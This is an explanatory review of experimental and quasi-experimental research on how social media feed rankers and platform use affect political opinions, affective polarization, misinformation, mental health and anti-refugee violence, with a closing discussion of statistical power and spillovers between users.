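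By a rough calculation, the emergency measures could account for nearly half of the difference in untrustworthy content between the two feeds. If the amount in the chronological feed is set at 100, the algorithmic feed had 59. If the measures had cut that figure by 24%, the ordinary ranker would have shown about 78, which is still less than the chronological feed, but by 22 rather than 41. The true correction is probably smaller, because the measures were in place for at most a little over half of the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues concede that a surge of false claims around the election may have inflated their 24%.

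In their original paper, Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. That caveat partly addresses the criticism, but readers would not have learned from it that the ranking system changed during the experiment.

The criticism is mainly about what people saw. It doesn't show that the ordinary ranker would have polarized anyone, but it narrows what the experiment tested, and the company documents narrow it further. In spring 2020, Facebook reduced the part of its formula that rewarded chains of comments on political posts, and by September it had cut the weight on angry reactions to zero. The experiment therefore didn't test the 2018 and 2019 formula that publishers and political parties complained about.

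The other two experiments kept both groups on Facebook's algorithmic feed, so the emergency measures presumably applied to everyone in them. The comparison between groups would then still be fair, but both groups would have seen an unusually restrained feed. Bagchi and colleagues add that platforms don't have to announce major changes to their rankers, so outsiders can't tell what a control group was seeing. They don't accuse Meta of changing the feed to influence the study.

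### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between a "For you" tab, where the company's algorithm chose the posts, and a "Following" tab, which showed posts in chronological order from accounts they followed. Researchers could therefore run an experiment without the company's help by paying people to stay on one tab. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this with Americans who used X at least several times a month.

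Of the 4,965 people who finished the study, 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and 1,206 the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one feed or the other, with even odds, for about seven weeks between July and September. They could therefore see the effects of switching the algorithm on for people who had avoided it and switching it off for people who were used to it. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time.

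Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one changed people's political opinions. Of those who switched, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.8 to 10.2 percentage points). Those who switched were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively (1.8 to 13.0) and 4.7 points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration, inflation and crime (0.7 to 8.7).

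The next table shows results for combined measures, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more engagement or more conservative views. All the figures for switching on are statistically significant except the last, and none of those for switching off are.

| Measure | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
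| Investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the Ukraine war | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes together | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A shift of 0.12 SD is small. If the scores followed a normal distribution, then about 53% of the time a random person from the group that switched on would hold more conservative views than one from the group that stayed. Still, seven weeks is a short time to move opinions on a war and a former president, since Americans were already hearing about both from many other sources. The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views barely moving, but the sample is too small to test this properly.

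If the algorithm influenced people only while it was running, switching it off should have moved the other group about 0.12 SD in the liberal direction. The estimate was 0.02 SD in the conservative direction, and its P value implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06, so a full reversal is very unlikely in this group. Chance is a poor explanation for the missing reversal, because this group was three times as large as the group that switched the algorithm on.

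Some participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both their chronological and algorithmic feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. Posts from news organizations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed and 11.3% of the algorithmic feed, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The share of conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%. Liberal posts were more common than conservative posts in both feeds, and the algorithm raised their share only slightly.

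A move to the right is not a harm in itself, and people who share those views may welcome it. The experiment matters to the argument about narrow systems because a company's ordinary ranking of posts changed some users' views on public affairs, without any malfunction and without propagandists having to break the rules. The experiment can't show whether ranking by engagement or some other choice by X caused the change. Gauthier and colleagues say the effects depend on the platform owner's preferences, although the earlier comparison by a team that included Twitter staff had found a lean to the right before Elon Musk bought the company.

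### Accounts that people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm's influence continues after people switch it off because it changes whom they follow. For example, a man on the "For you" tab might see a post by an activist he had never heard of, like it and follow her. When he goes back to the chronological "Following" tab, he sees her posts there too.

The data fit this explanation. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm ended up following at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The researchers also worked out what each person's chronological feed would contain at the end of the study. It held 60% more posts by conservative accounts for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had not. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts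 people followed.

Suppose a ranker shifts a person's opinions by D through the posts it currently chooses for her, and by F through the accounts it has led her to follow. Switching the ranker on for a new user adds D + F. Switching it off for an established user removes only D, because she still follows those accounts. An experiment that only switches ranking off can therefore show no effect even when F is large. On X, switching ranking on had an effect of 0.12 and switching it off had an effect of about zero, so in this model nearly all of the effect would be F.

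The 2020 experiments only took things away from people who had used Facebook for years. Nyhan and colleagues warned at the time that showing people less content from their own side might not undo the effects of having shown them more. Something like F probably exists on Facebook too, since Monica Lee, a researcher at the company, found in 2016 that its recommendations accounted for most joins to extremist groups. This could also explain why experiments in which people leave a platform sometimes find political effects, because leaving also removes the accounts they followed.

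The explanation has weak points. People who had chosen a chronological feed were older and more educated, and they used X more for news. Reweighting the sample to correct for such differences didn't change the results, but these users may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as a stronger wish for control. The increase in followed accounts also looks small beside the shift in opinions. The share of people who followed a conservative account was 3.7 points higher, while the share who liked Zelensky was 7.4 points lower. But the first figure leaves out people who already followed one conservative account and added others, so the comparison isn't decisive. Changed opinions may also persist after the posts that changed them disappear.

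The mechanism also does not explain the main finding of the 2020 studies. Affective polarization on X did not change when people switched the algorithm off or on. So Gauthier and colleagues give good reason to think that Facebook's ranker may have influenced opinions about issues, but much less reason to think that the 2020 studies missed an effect on hostility between the parties.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

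Other researchers have used a browser extension to change the ranking itself. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to the method, explains that the extension intercepts the data that a platform sends to fill the page, so researchers can reorder, edit or add posts before the user sees them. They don't need the platform's permission. The method works on the web version of a site, so participants have to use a computer rather than the phone app.

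In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used it on X in the summer of 2024. *Science* published the work in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of them. For example, a post would qualify if it called the other party's voters traitors, told readers not to befriend them, rejected any compromise and urged officials to ignore a court ruling. Hostile posts made up about 10.6% of participants' feeds.

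The experiment lasted ten days, and the researchers left the feeds unchanged for the first three. In one group of 727 people, they then moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a random subset, which cut exposure by 91%. In another group of 529, they added hostile posts from the participant's own side to some of the feeds, an average of about 11 a day, which raised exposure by 23%.

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more ended it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). In short surveys inside the feed, anger fell by about 5 points on a 100-point scale with fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 with more, but the survey after the experiment found no lasting change in emotions. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension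 on their feed, so few can have adjusted their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted.

The opposite effects of the two changes are strong evidence that hostile posts make people colder towards the other party. But the intervals come close to zero and leave the size of the effect very uncertain. Oddly, a 23% increase had about as large an effect as a 91% reduction. Perhaps adding a few insults from one's own side matters more than removing many, or perhaps the true effects differ in size and the experiment was too small to show it.

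Piccardi and colleagues compare their two-degree effect to about three years of the long rise in partisan dislike among Americans. The comparison makes the effect easier to grasp, but it also makes it sound more lasting than anyone has shown, since the final survey came the day after the experiment ended.

Piccardi and colleagues' experiment tested the effect of hostile political posts, not of X's ranker, so blaming engagement ranking also requires evidence that it promotes those posts. They found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This suggests that the ranker would promote hostility mainly by promoting politics. Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter provides more direct evidence, finding that the political tweets the ranker chose were more hostile than those in a chronological feed. Together, the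 two studies suggest that engagement ranking should make people slightly colder, but Gauthier and colleagues did not detect this when they tested X's ranker as a whole. This may be partly because a chronological feed removes far fewer hostile posts than Piccardi's extension did.

### Five alternative rankers

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) simultaneously tested five rankers that a company might use in place of its current one to reduce hostility. They chose three through a competition among researchers and picked the other two themselves. Those two relied on software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to rate the tone of posts, and Jigsaw partly funded their tests.

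The extension changed what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. The analysis covers 9,386 people who kept it installed for at least a week. The test ran from September 2024 to February 2025, which included a US election and the new president's inauguration. The control group kept each platform's normal ranking.

| Ranker | What it did | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
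| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks on identity and outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals held conservative views, or the reverse | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets of varied leanings, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 SD |

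Averaged over all five, polarization fell by 0.027 SD, and the gap between how people rated their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Part of the narrowing came from people rating their own party lower, which some would not consider an improvement. But general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, so participants did not just become more negative.

The evidence for the average effect is moderate. Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes in advance. If the rankers had done nothing and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance test. The researchers point out that all five rankers moved polarization in the same direction, but this adds less support than five independent comparisons would, because all five were compared with the same control group. If that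 group happened to be a little too hostile, every ranker would appear to reduce polarization. Stronger support comes from similar effects in two other studies, one by Piccardi and colleagues that used a different method and an earlier experiment in which Facebook users subscribed to news outlets from the other political side.

People with the alternative rankers spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. X, at least, could apparently have made its ranker less divisive without losing any of its users' time. But participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, perhaps because these replaced posts from familiar accounts with posts from strangers.

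This experiment answers a different question from the one about chronological feeds. It shows that feeds can leave people a little less hostile than the current ones do, but not that the current ones made them hostile. Adding good journalism to a feed might improve people's attitudes even if the original feed had done them no harm. The distinction may matter less to a regulator than to a historian, since preventing a harm and providing a benefit can require the same change to the software.

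Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranker for everyone. The extension could not change what people saw on their phones, where most use takes place. It also could not change what their friends posted or what creators were rewarded for, whereas a new ranker for all users would change both. The expectation is reasonable, but experiments on individual users cannot confirm it.

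### Years of use, other countries and violence

The longest of these experiments lasted six months, and most participants had probably been using the platforms for years. Nyhan and colleagues say their design can't capture the effects of earlier use or effects that build up over years, though they found no sign that results differed with the number of years since people joined Facebook. Stray and colleagues argue that six months is enough to reach a stable result, because users adjust to a changed ranker in about three months. That figure comes from industry experience with how people use platforms, and distrust of one's neighbours could easily take longer to form or fade.

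All the participants lived in the United States, where people have strong party loyalties and get political news from many places besides social media. Nyhan and colleagues suggest this variety of sources as one reason for their null result, since even a large change to Facebook affects only a small part of what Americans hear about politics. In Myanmar in 2017, Facebook might have supplied most of what a new internet user read, so a similar change to the feed could have mattered far more. Nobody has run a comparable experiment in a country like that, so the American results are weak evidence about the places where critics think feeds did the most damage.

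None of the experiments measured violence. Stray and colleagues asked people how much they supported partisan violence and how much they thought others did, and neither answer changed significantly. They also acknowledge that scholars disagree about whether affective polarization leads to political violence. If it doesn't, an experiment could shift feeling-thermometer ratings by several degrees without making anyone safer. Acts of violence are too rare to detect a change in a sample of a few thousand people. Mobs also form among people who influence one another, while these experiments treat people individually.

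Ethical rules also limit the designs. Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded content partly because increasing it might have harmed people, and they agreed in advance to stop before the election if certain measures of participants' welfare shifted much more than expected. Piccardi and colleagues did add hostile posts, but only for a week. Researchers could not ethically reproduce what critics say happened in Myanmar, because they would have to show people months of threats and rumours about a minority living beside them, which is what the critics accuse Facebook of doing.

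## Studies of leaving platforms and of their spread

The experiments on ranking changed feeds one person at a time and kept everyone on the platform. Other researchers have studied whole platforms by paying people to leave, comparing places where a platform arrived or broke down at different times, and asking users how much they would have to be paid to quit. Some of these studies can detect effects that spread from person to person. But they rarely isolate the effect of ranking, because someone who leaves Instagram loses her friends' photographs as well as the algorithm that ranks them.

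### Paying people to leave

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment run before the 2018 US midterm elections. The main sample was people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and would accept $102 to deactivate their accounts for a month. The researchers randomly chose whom to pay. People who left reported higher well-being, and their positions on political issues were 0.10 SD less polarized, but they knew less about the news. They also used Facebook less after the payments stopped.

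Before the 2020 presidential election, a team from universities and Meta repeated the experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the political results. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for the first week. Offering both groups money to leave made it less likely that one group would guess what the researchers hoped to hear. The comparison between the groups covers the remaining five weeks.

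On a typical day in those five weeks, 15% to 20% of the people paid to leave still used the platform, compared with about 90% of the control group. The researchers corrected for this by scaling up the difference between the groups. The payment cut Facebook use by about 87%, so a raw difference of 0.052 SD would become an estimated effect of 0.060 SD for leaving completely.

The next table gives the main results in standard deviations. The results on mood come from *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). The team tested 61 outcomes, and "not significant" here means that a result was not statistically significant after a correction for testing so many.

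| Outcome | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Better emotional state | +0.060 | +0.041 (not significant) |
| Political participation | −0.167 | −0.090 |
| Political knowledge | −0.033 (not significant) | About +0.01 (not significant) |
| Affective polarization | −0.031 (not significant) | −0.030 (not significant) |

The small change in knowledge among people who left Facebook combines two larger, opposing ones. They became worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by 0.098 SD. They may also have become better at rejecting false stories then circulating, such as the claim that millions had cast fraudulent ballots, though the improvement of 0.042 SD was not significant. Facebook apparently kept people informed and may also have misinformed them, so a regulator who counted only the false stories would miss part of what people lost by leaving.

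The fall in political participation was probably less serious than it sounds. It came mostly from people posting less about politics and signing fewer petitions online, which was partly inevitable because they could not post on Facebook without an account. Voter turnout did not change, and the study ruled out effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction.

Allcott and colleagues describe the effects on polarization as close to zero, and cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978. At that rate, the Facebook estimate of 0.031 SD would undo about a year and a half of growth, with a confidence interval from almost nothing to nearly three years. The estimate is close to the 0.027 SD that Stray and colleagues found when they changed people's rankers. The result rules out a large effect over five weeks, but not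 a smaller one that would matter if it lasted.

The two experiments disagree more clearly about positions on issues. Leaving Facebook made people less polarized by 0.10 SD in 2018, while the 2020 study ruled out changes of more than 0.04 SD. In *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Matthew Gentzkow suggests that people know so much about the issues during a presidential campaign that Facebook adds little. The two surveys also asked about different issues, and the feed itself may have been less polarizing in 2020, after Facebook had revised its ranking formula. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

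### How much better people felt

The surveys asked how much of the past four weeks people had spent feeling happy, depressed or anxious. People who left Facebook reported the clearest improvement in happiness, at 0.064 SD. The improvement in anxiety was the smallest, at 0.028 SD, and could be due to chance.

A 2025 post about these numbers on the economics blog Marginal Revolution was titled *Is this a lot or a little?* Allcott and colleagues offer several comparisons for judging the size of the effects. Leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to the 52.4th. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the effect is equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by an average of 0.27 SD, more than four times the effect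 of leaving Facebook. But the control group's mood worsened by 0.07 to 0.09 SD around the election, and leaving either platform would have prevented about half of that decline or more.

The effect is small for a typical user, but about as large as the 0.05 SD shift that could push millions of people past a threshold, depending on who shifts. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD, while the estimates for men and for older women were less than half as large. With Facebook, people over 35 seemed to gain more than younger users. These results fit public worries about Instagram and young women, but the researchers did not plan these particular comparisons in advance, and the difference between the four Instagram groups narrowly missed significance at the 5% level.

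Earlier experiments usually found larger effects. Allcott and colleagues identified seven in which people gave up social media for at least a week, with estimates from 0.02 to 0.47 SD and a weighted average of 0.11 SD. The highest estimate came from a study of only 140 people. Small studies tend to overstate effects when journals prefer significant results, because their results are significant only if the estimate happens to be large. The 2020 figures are therefore probably a better guide, at least for adults who resemble the participants.

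It is uncertain how far these results apply to Facebook users in general. Meta invited 10.6 million users, and 17,802 of those in the main sample completed the final survey, about one in 600. The researchers gave more weight to people from underrepresented groups, but this can't correct for differences they didn't measure. People who already suspect that Facebook makes them miserable may be quicker to accept money to leave and more likely to feel better afterwards.

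The experiment's results also depend on how people used the time they gained. Among participants who let the researchers track their phone use, those who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total time on apps barely changed because they used TikTok, YouTube, web browsers and other apps more. Those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on phone apps overall.

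The 2020 results show how much worse Facebook and Instagram were than whatever replaced them, so they could understate the harm that all engagement-ranked feeds do together. If every minute on any such feed lowered mood by the same small amount, a woman who replaced 20 minutes of Instagram with 20 minutes of TikTok would feel no better. An experiment on people like her would find that Instagram had no effect, although both apps were harming her.

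### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

A person who quits a platform alone still lives among people who use it. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) avoided this limit by studying communities that gained access all at once. Facebook began at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until it opened to the public in September 2006. During the college rollout, a student needed an email address from a college that had access to join. By September 2005, the first 100 colleges averaged 86 Facebook users per 100 undergraduates.

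The researchers combined the launch dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a health survey that students took between 2000 and 2008. They used difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose that average distress rises from 20 to 24 points at one college when Facebook arrives, and from 15 to 17 at another college without Facebook yet. The method subtracts the second rise from the first and attributes the remaining 2 points to Facebook. The subtraction removes the colleges' different starting points and the effect of anything that affected students everywhere equally, such as a weak job market.

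Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 SD. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that this is about 22% of the effect of losing a job, and is equivalent to a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. The effect was strongest among students whose age, sex and similar characteristics put them at higher risk of mental illness, and it grew with longer exposure.

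Students seem to have suffered by comparing themselves with others. The effect was larger for those who lived off campus, came from poorer families or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. These students may have felt that they were missing out. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without Facebook, distress would have changed by the same number of points at both kinds of college. Dean Eckles, a researcher who previously worked for Facebook and Twitter, questions this assumption in Statistical Modeling's *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023). The first colleges to get Facebook were mostly elite universities, while the last included many community colleges. Students at the first colleges already had worse mental health, by about as much as the effect the study attributes to Facebook.

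Such a gap matters if distress grows in proportion to its starting level. In the example above, suppose distress rises by a fifth at both colleges for reasons unrelated to Facebook, from 20 to 24 points at the first and from 15 to 18 at the second. The difference-in-differences estimate of Facebook's effect would then be 1 point too high.

Eckles added that the result is statistically significant only if the analysis includes both the earliest and the latest colleges. Without the earliest group, the estimate falls from 0.085 to 0.059 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.02 to 0.14. That interval contains both zero and the original estimate, so this check neither confirms nor refutes the effect. Braghieri and colleagues replied that students at the earliest colleges were more vulnerable and had Facebook for longer, so leaving them out would lower the average even if the method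 were sound. Eckles answered that greater vulnerability is a reason to doubt that the trends were parallel.

Another analysis in the paper compares students at the same college who had access to Facebook for different numbers of semesters. This comparison doesn't rely on parallel trends between colleges, but students with longer exposure have usually also been at college longer, which could itself affect their mental health. Overall, the study offers moderate evidence that Facebook made students' mental health worse, but it doesn't estimate the size of the effect very precisely.

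Facebook in 2004 and 2005 had profiles and lists of friends but no news feed to rank, so the harm, if real, did not come from a recommender system. The study supports the idea that a product can slightly harm a whole community while working as its makers intended, but it can't show that ranking caused such harm. It also suggests that replacing today's rankers with chronological feeds might leave some of the harm in place, because students could still compare their lives with those of their friends.

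### Facebook outages and attacks on refugees

Studies of whole regions can also measure acts of violence, which are too rare for experiments on individuals to measure. Braghieri and colleagues cite studies that found more hate crime as Twitter spread and as the social network VK spread in Russia. VK's spread also led more people to join protests, which many would consider a benefit.

Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the flames of hate*, studied attacks on refugees in Germany. They found that anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook predicted attacks in municipalities where people used social media more than in otherwise similar ones. This alone doesn't show that Facebook contributed to the attacks. Places with heavy social media use may, for example, have more angry young men, who would react to the same news on television.

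To separate these explanations, Müller and Schwarz used the timing of major Facebook and internet outages, which neither the attackers nor the refugees controlled. In a hypothetical example, one group of towns uses Facebook heavily and a similar group uses it lightly.

| Week | Attacks, heavy use | Attacks, light use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little hostility online | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Much hostility online | 5 | 3 | 2 |
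| Much hostility, but Facebook is down | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If angry young men who watched television fully explained the gap of 2 attacks, it should remain while Facebook is down. If it disappears, as in the table, Facebook probably helped turn hostility into violence. In an earlier version of the paper, Müller and Schwarz (2019) reported that outages "fully undo" the link between social media and hate crime. They also found a weaker effect when other news events distracted people. They found no effect for posts that were not about refugees, which makes it less likely that attacks simply rise whenever people are active on Facebook.

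The design fails if outages affect attacks, or the recording of attacks, other than by reducing Facebook use. An internet outage may also cut off news sites and the messaging attackers use to organise, so it is a weaker test of Facebook's role than a failure of Facebook alone. Major outages are also rare, so there are few days on which to observe a change.

An outage stops everything on Facebook, including groups and posts from people users chose to follow, so it can't isolate the effect of ranking. A chronological feed might have spread the same hostility. The earlier version of the paper reports a stronger effect where users interacted more with one another. This fits the idea that shares and comments helped spread the hostility, but people can share posts without a ranker.

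The method can detect only a quick kind of harm, because an outage is too short to undo years of slowly growing prejudice.

### When quitting alone costs more than quitting together

Most people don't leave these platforms unless someone pays them. Economists often treat the payment a person demands to give up a free product as a measure of what it is worth to her, so a company could cite the $102 a month from the 2018 experiment as evidence that Facebook benefits its users.

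In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) argue that this measure can go wrong when a popular product harms people who don't use it. A student who quits Instagram alone may miss invitations and jokes that everyone around her shares there. She may therefore demand a large payment to quit, even if she would be happier if nobody used the app.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each student is $10 a month worse off when everyone uses an app than when nobody does. A student who quits while the others stay is left out, which makes her $60 a month worse off than if nobody used it. She therefore needs at least $50 a month to quit alone, although she would pay up to $10 a month to make the app disappear. For 1,000 such students, the usual method would give a benefit of $50,000 a month when the app is actually costing them $10,000, because it counts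 the harm of being left out, which the app creates, as a benefit of using the app.

Bursztyn and colleagues tested this for TikTok and Instagram in experiments that gave college students a financial incentive to answer truthfully. By the usual measure, both apps benefited their users, but the total became negative once the researchers counted the harm to non-users. They call this a product market trap, in which active users of a platform would prefer it not to exist.

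Their result weakens the argument that a platform must be good for people because they keep coming back. It also suggests that deactivation experiments may understate the gain from everyone leaving. The people who left Instagram in 2020 did so while their friends kept using it, so any improvement in their mood came despite the invitations they missed. The experiments could instead overstate the gain if friends lost touch once the whole group had left.

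The survey also has limits. College students see each other every day and can easily arrange a party without an app, whereas a migrant whose family lives abroad might find a world without Instagram much worse. Students also had to predict how they would feel in a world they had not experienced as adults, and they may have pictured long conversations with friends when they would more likely have switched to another app. A trap of this kind doesn't require engagement ranking. People who refused to join a platform with a chronological feed could also miss out, so the remedy might have to be a rule that applies to a whole group of friends.

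### The dispute over teenagers

Much of the public argument concerns adolescents. Braghieri and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2023 that social media is a major cause of a mental illness epidemic among teenage girls. Candice Odgers, another psychologist, questioned that explanation in *Nature* in 2024.

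The sceptics have a strong case against the most common kinds of evidence. Eckles criticizes graphs that plot mental health over time and mark when a technology appeared, since many other things changed in the same years. Surveys that find more depression among heavy users may do so because depression leads to heavier use. When Allcott and colleagues checked such methods against their own experiment, comparing heavy and light users or following the same people over time gave estimates that were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. More studies of the same kind would therefore not settle the matter.

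The better studies don't settle the question either, because they involved adults and college students. Among people aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram for five weeks improved mood by an amount equal to about 17% of the rise in young adults' distress between 2008 and 2022. Five weeks away from one app may have a very different effect from growing up among friends who all use it, so this result doesn't show that Instagram caused 17% of the rise. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades. They acknowledge that this figure depends on relatively strong assumptions. It also applies an uncertain estimate from 2004 and 2005 to later years, when Facebook changed greatly.

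The sceptics are therefore right that nobody has shown social media to be the main cause of the decline. That doesn't mean it had little effect on teenagers, because a small average effect on adults who quit alone is weak evidence about 13-year-olds whose whole class is online.

Age limits could provide more direct evidence, because they remove many friends from a platform at once. Since December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Researchers can use the college study's method to compare changes in mental health among 14- and 15-year-olds with changes among 16- and 17-year-olds. If the limit kept only half of the younger group off the platforms, an improvement of 0.10 SD for each child who left would appear as 0.05 SD for the group, unless the friends of those who left also benefited. Older teenagers'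 mental health might also change because some of their friends had left, which would make the comparison less clear.

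## Why the studies disagree

Experiments that change individual users' feeds or pay them to leave a platform mostly find small effects or none. But investigators in Myanmar, and economists who studied attacks on refugees in Germany, linked the same kind of platform to serious violence. The results for mood are closer. Allcott and colleagues found that leaving Facebook improved people's mood by somewhat less than Facebook's arrival at American colleges had worsened it, and the difference could be due to chance. However, no experiment on individuals has found anything that would lead one to expect mobs or massacres.

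The experiments may have missed effects that are very small or that pass between people, or they may have run in the wrong places for too short a time. The large claims may also be mistaken, at least about ranking. More than one of these explanations could be true.

### Effects too small to detect

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If a trial splits N people evenly between two groups, the smallest effect it can detect with that power, in standard deviations, is about

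2.8 × √(4/N)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the usual 5% significance test, and 0.84, the extra margin needed to pass that test 80% of the time. With 20,000 people, the smallest effect the trial can detect 80% of the time is 0.04 SD. If the true effect is 0.02 SD, the same trial has only about a 29% chance of detecting it, and researchers would need nearly 80,000 people to reach 80%. If people's answers before and after the trial correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answers lowers the detectable effect from 0.04 to about 0.03 SD.

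When people left a platform or used an alternative ranker, their affective polarization fell by an estimated 0.03 SD or so. These effects could be real but barely detectable in trials, though the experiment on X found no change.

Low statistical power can explain why a trial finds no effect, but not why other studies find large ones, since a trial that misses an effect of 0.02 SD would easily detect one of 0.20 SD. A tiny average effect is compatible with serious harm only if the harm is concentrated in a few people, adds up across very many, or reaches people in ways the trial did not measure.

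### Spillovers between users

Aronow, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data*, use the term interference for cases where a person's outcome depends on the treatments that other people receive. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, applies the idea to social media by defining two effects of quitting:

- The local effect is the average difference between a person's outcome if she alone quits and her outcome if nobody does.
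- The global effect is the average difference between her outcome if everyone quits and her outcome if nobody does.

Most published trials estimate something close to the local effect, while critics of social media usually make claims about the global one. Suppose a feed makes each user 0.02 SD more hostile through the posts she sees and another 0.08 SD through the hostility of people around her. If researchers take the feed away from her alone, her hostility falls by only 0.02 SD. The people around her are as hostile as before, and so are the people around those in the control group, so comparing the two groups misses the other 0.08 SD.

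Felton describes several ways this could happen to a teenager who quits. Her friends may show her posts on their own phones, pass on their low mood, or socialize online without her. The newspaper she reads may also have changed, because editors publish more of the bad news that people like to share.

Spillovers can be larger than the direct effect. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, cite the Facebook voting experiment, in which messages encouraging people to vote produced about 60,000 extra votes from recipients and another 280,000 from their friends. They expect individual trials to understate most effects of social media on society for similar reasons.

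That expectation is reasonable, but it may not always hold. Felton notes that widespread use can also push companies to remove harmful content, which would make the global effect smaller. Bak-Coleman and colleagues themselves give an example of trials overstating an effect. Crowd-sourced fact-checks looked effective in trials, but a model fitted to data from the 2020 US election predicted that they would barely change what people saw, because posts spread before the checks appeared. Later observations supported the model.

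If scale matters, people who quit in groups should each benefit more than people who quit alone. *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental* (2026) reports a test of this by the Indonesian polling firm SMRC and Princeton University. They recruited 1,502 adults in 30 provincial capitals and asked 399 of them to give up social media for a month. They asked another 701 to do the same together with any willing adults in their households. The other 402 carried on as usual, as a control group. The table gives each group's change relative to the control group, on scales from 0 to 100.

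| Measure | Asked to quit alone | Asked to quit with household |
|---|---|---|
| Overall well-being | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| Positive feelings | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| Sleep quality | +2.5 | +3.9 |
| Anxiety | −2.1 | −2.6 |
| Depression | −2.1 | −1.4 |

People who quit with their households improved significantly in sleep, anxiety and overall well-being, while those who quit alone improved significantly only in sleep. This is weak evidence for SMRC's conclusion that quitting together has wider benefits. The household group was much larger, so a smaller effect could reach significance in it, and depression fell more among people who quit alone. SMRC compared each group with the control group but did not report a test of the difference between the household group and those who quit alone. With samples of this size, such a test would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.18 SD or more.

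The comparison may also have understated the benefit of quitting together, because only about a third of the other household members complied, according to Felton.

### What it costs to randomize communities

Households are too small to capture what a feed does to public debate. To measure that, researchers would have to assign whole towns or large networks of friends to one feed or another. People in the same community tend to resemble one another, so a thousand people from one town provide much less information than a thousand from different towns. With k communities of m people each, the smallest detectable effect is about

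2.8 × √((4/k) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m))

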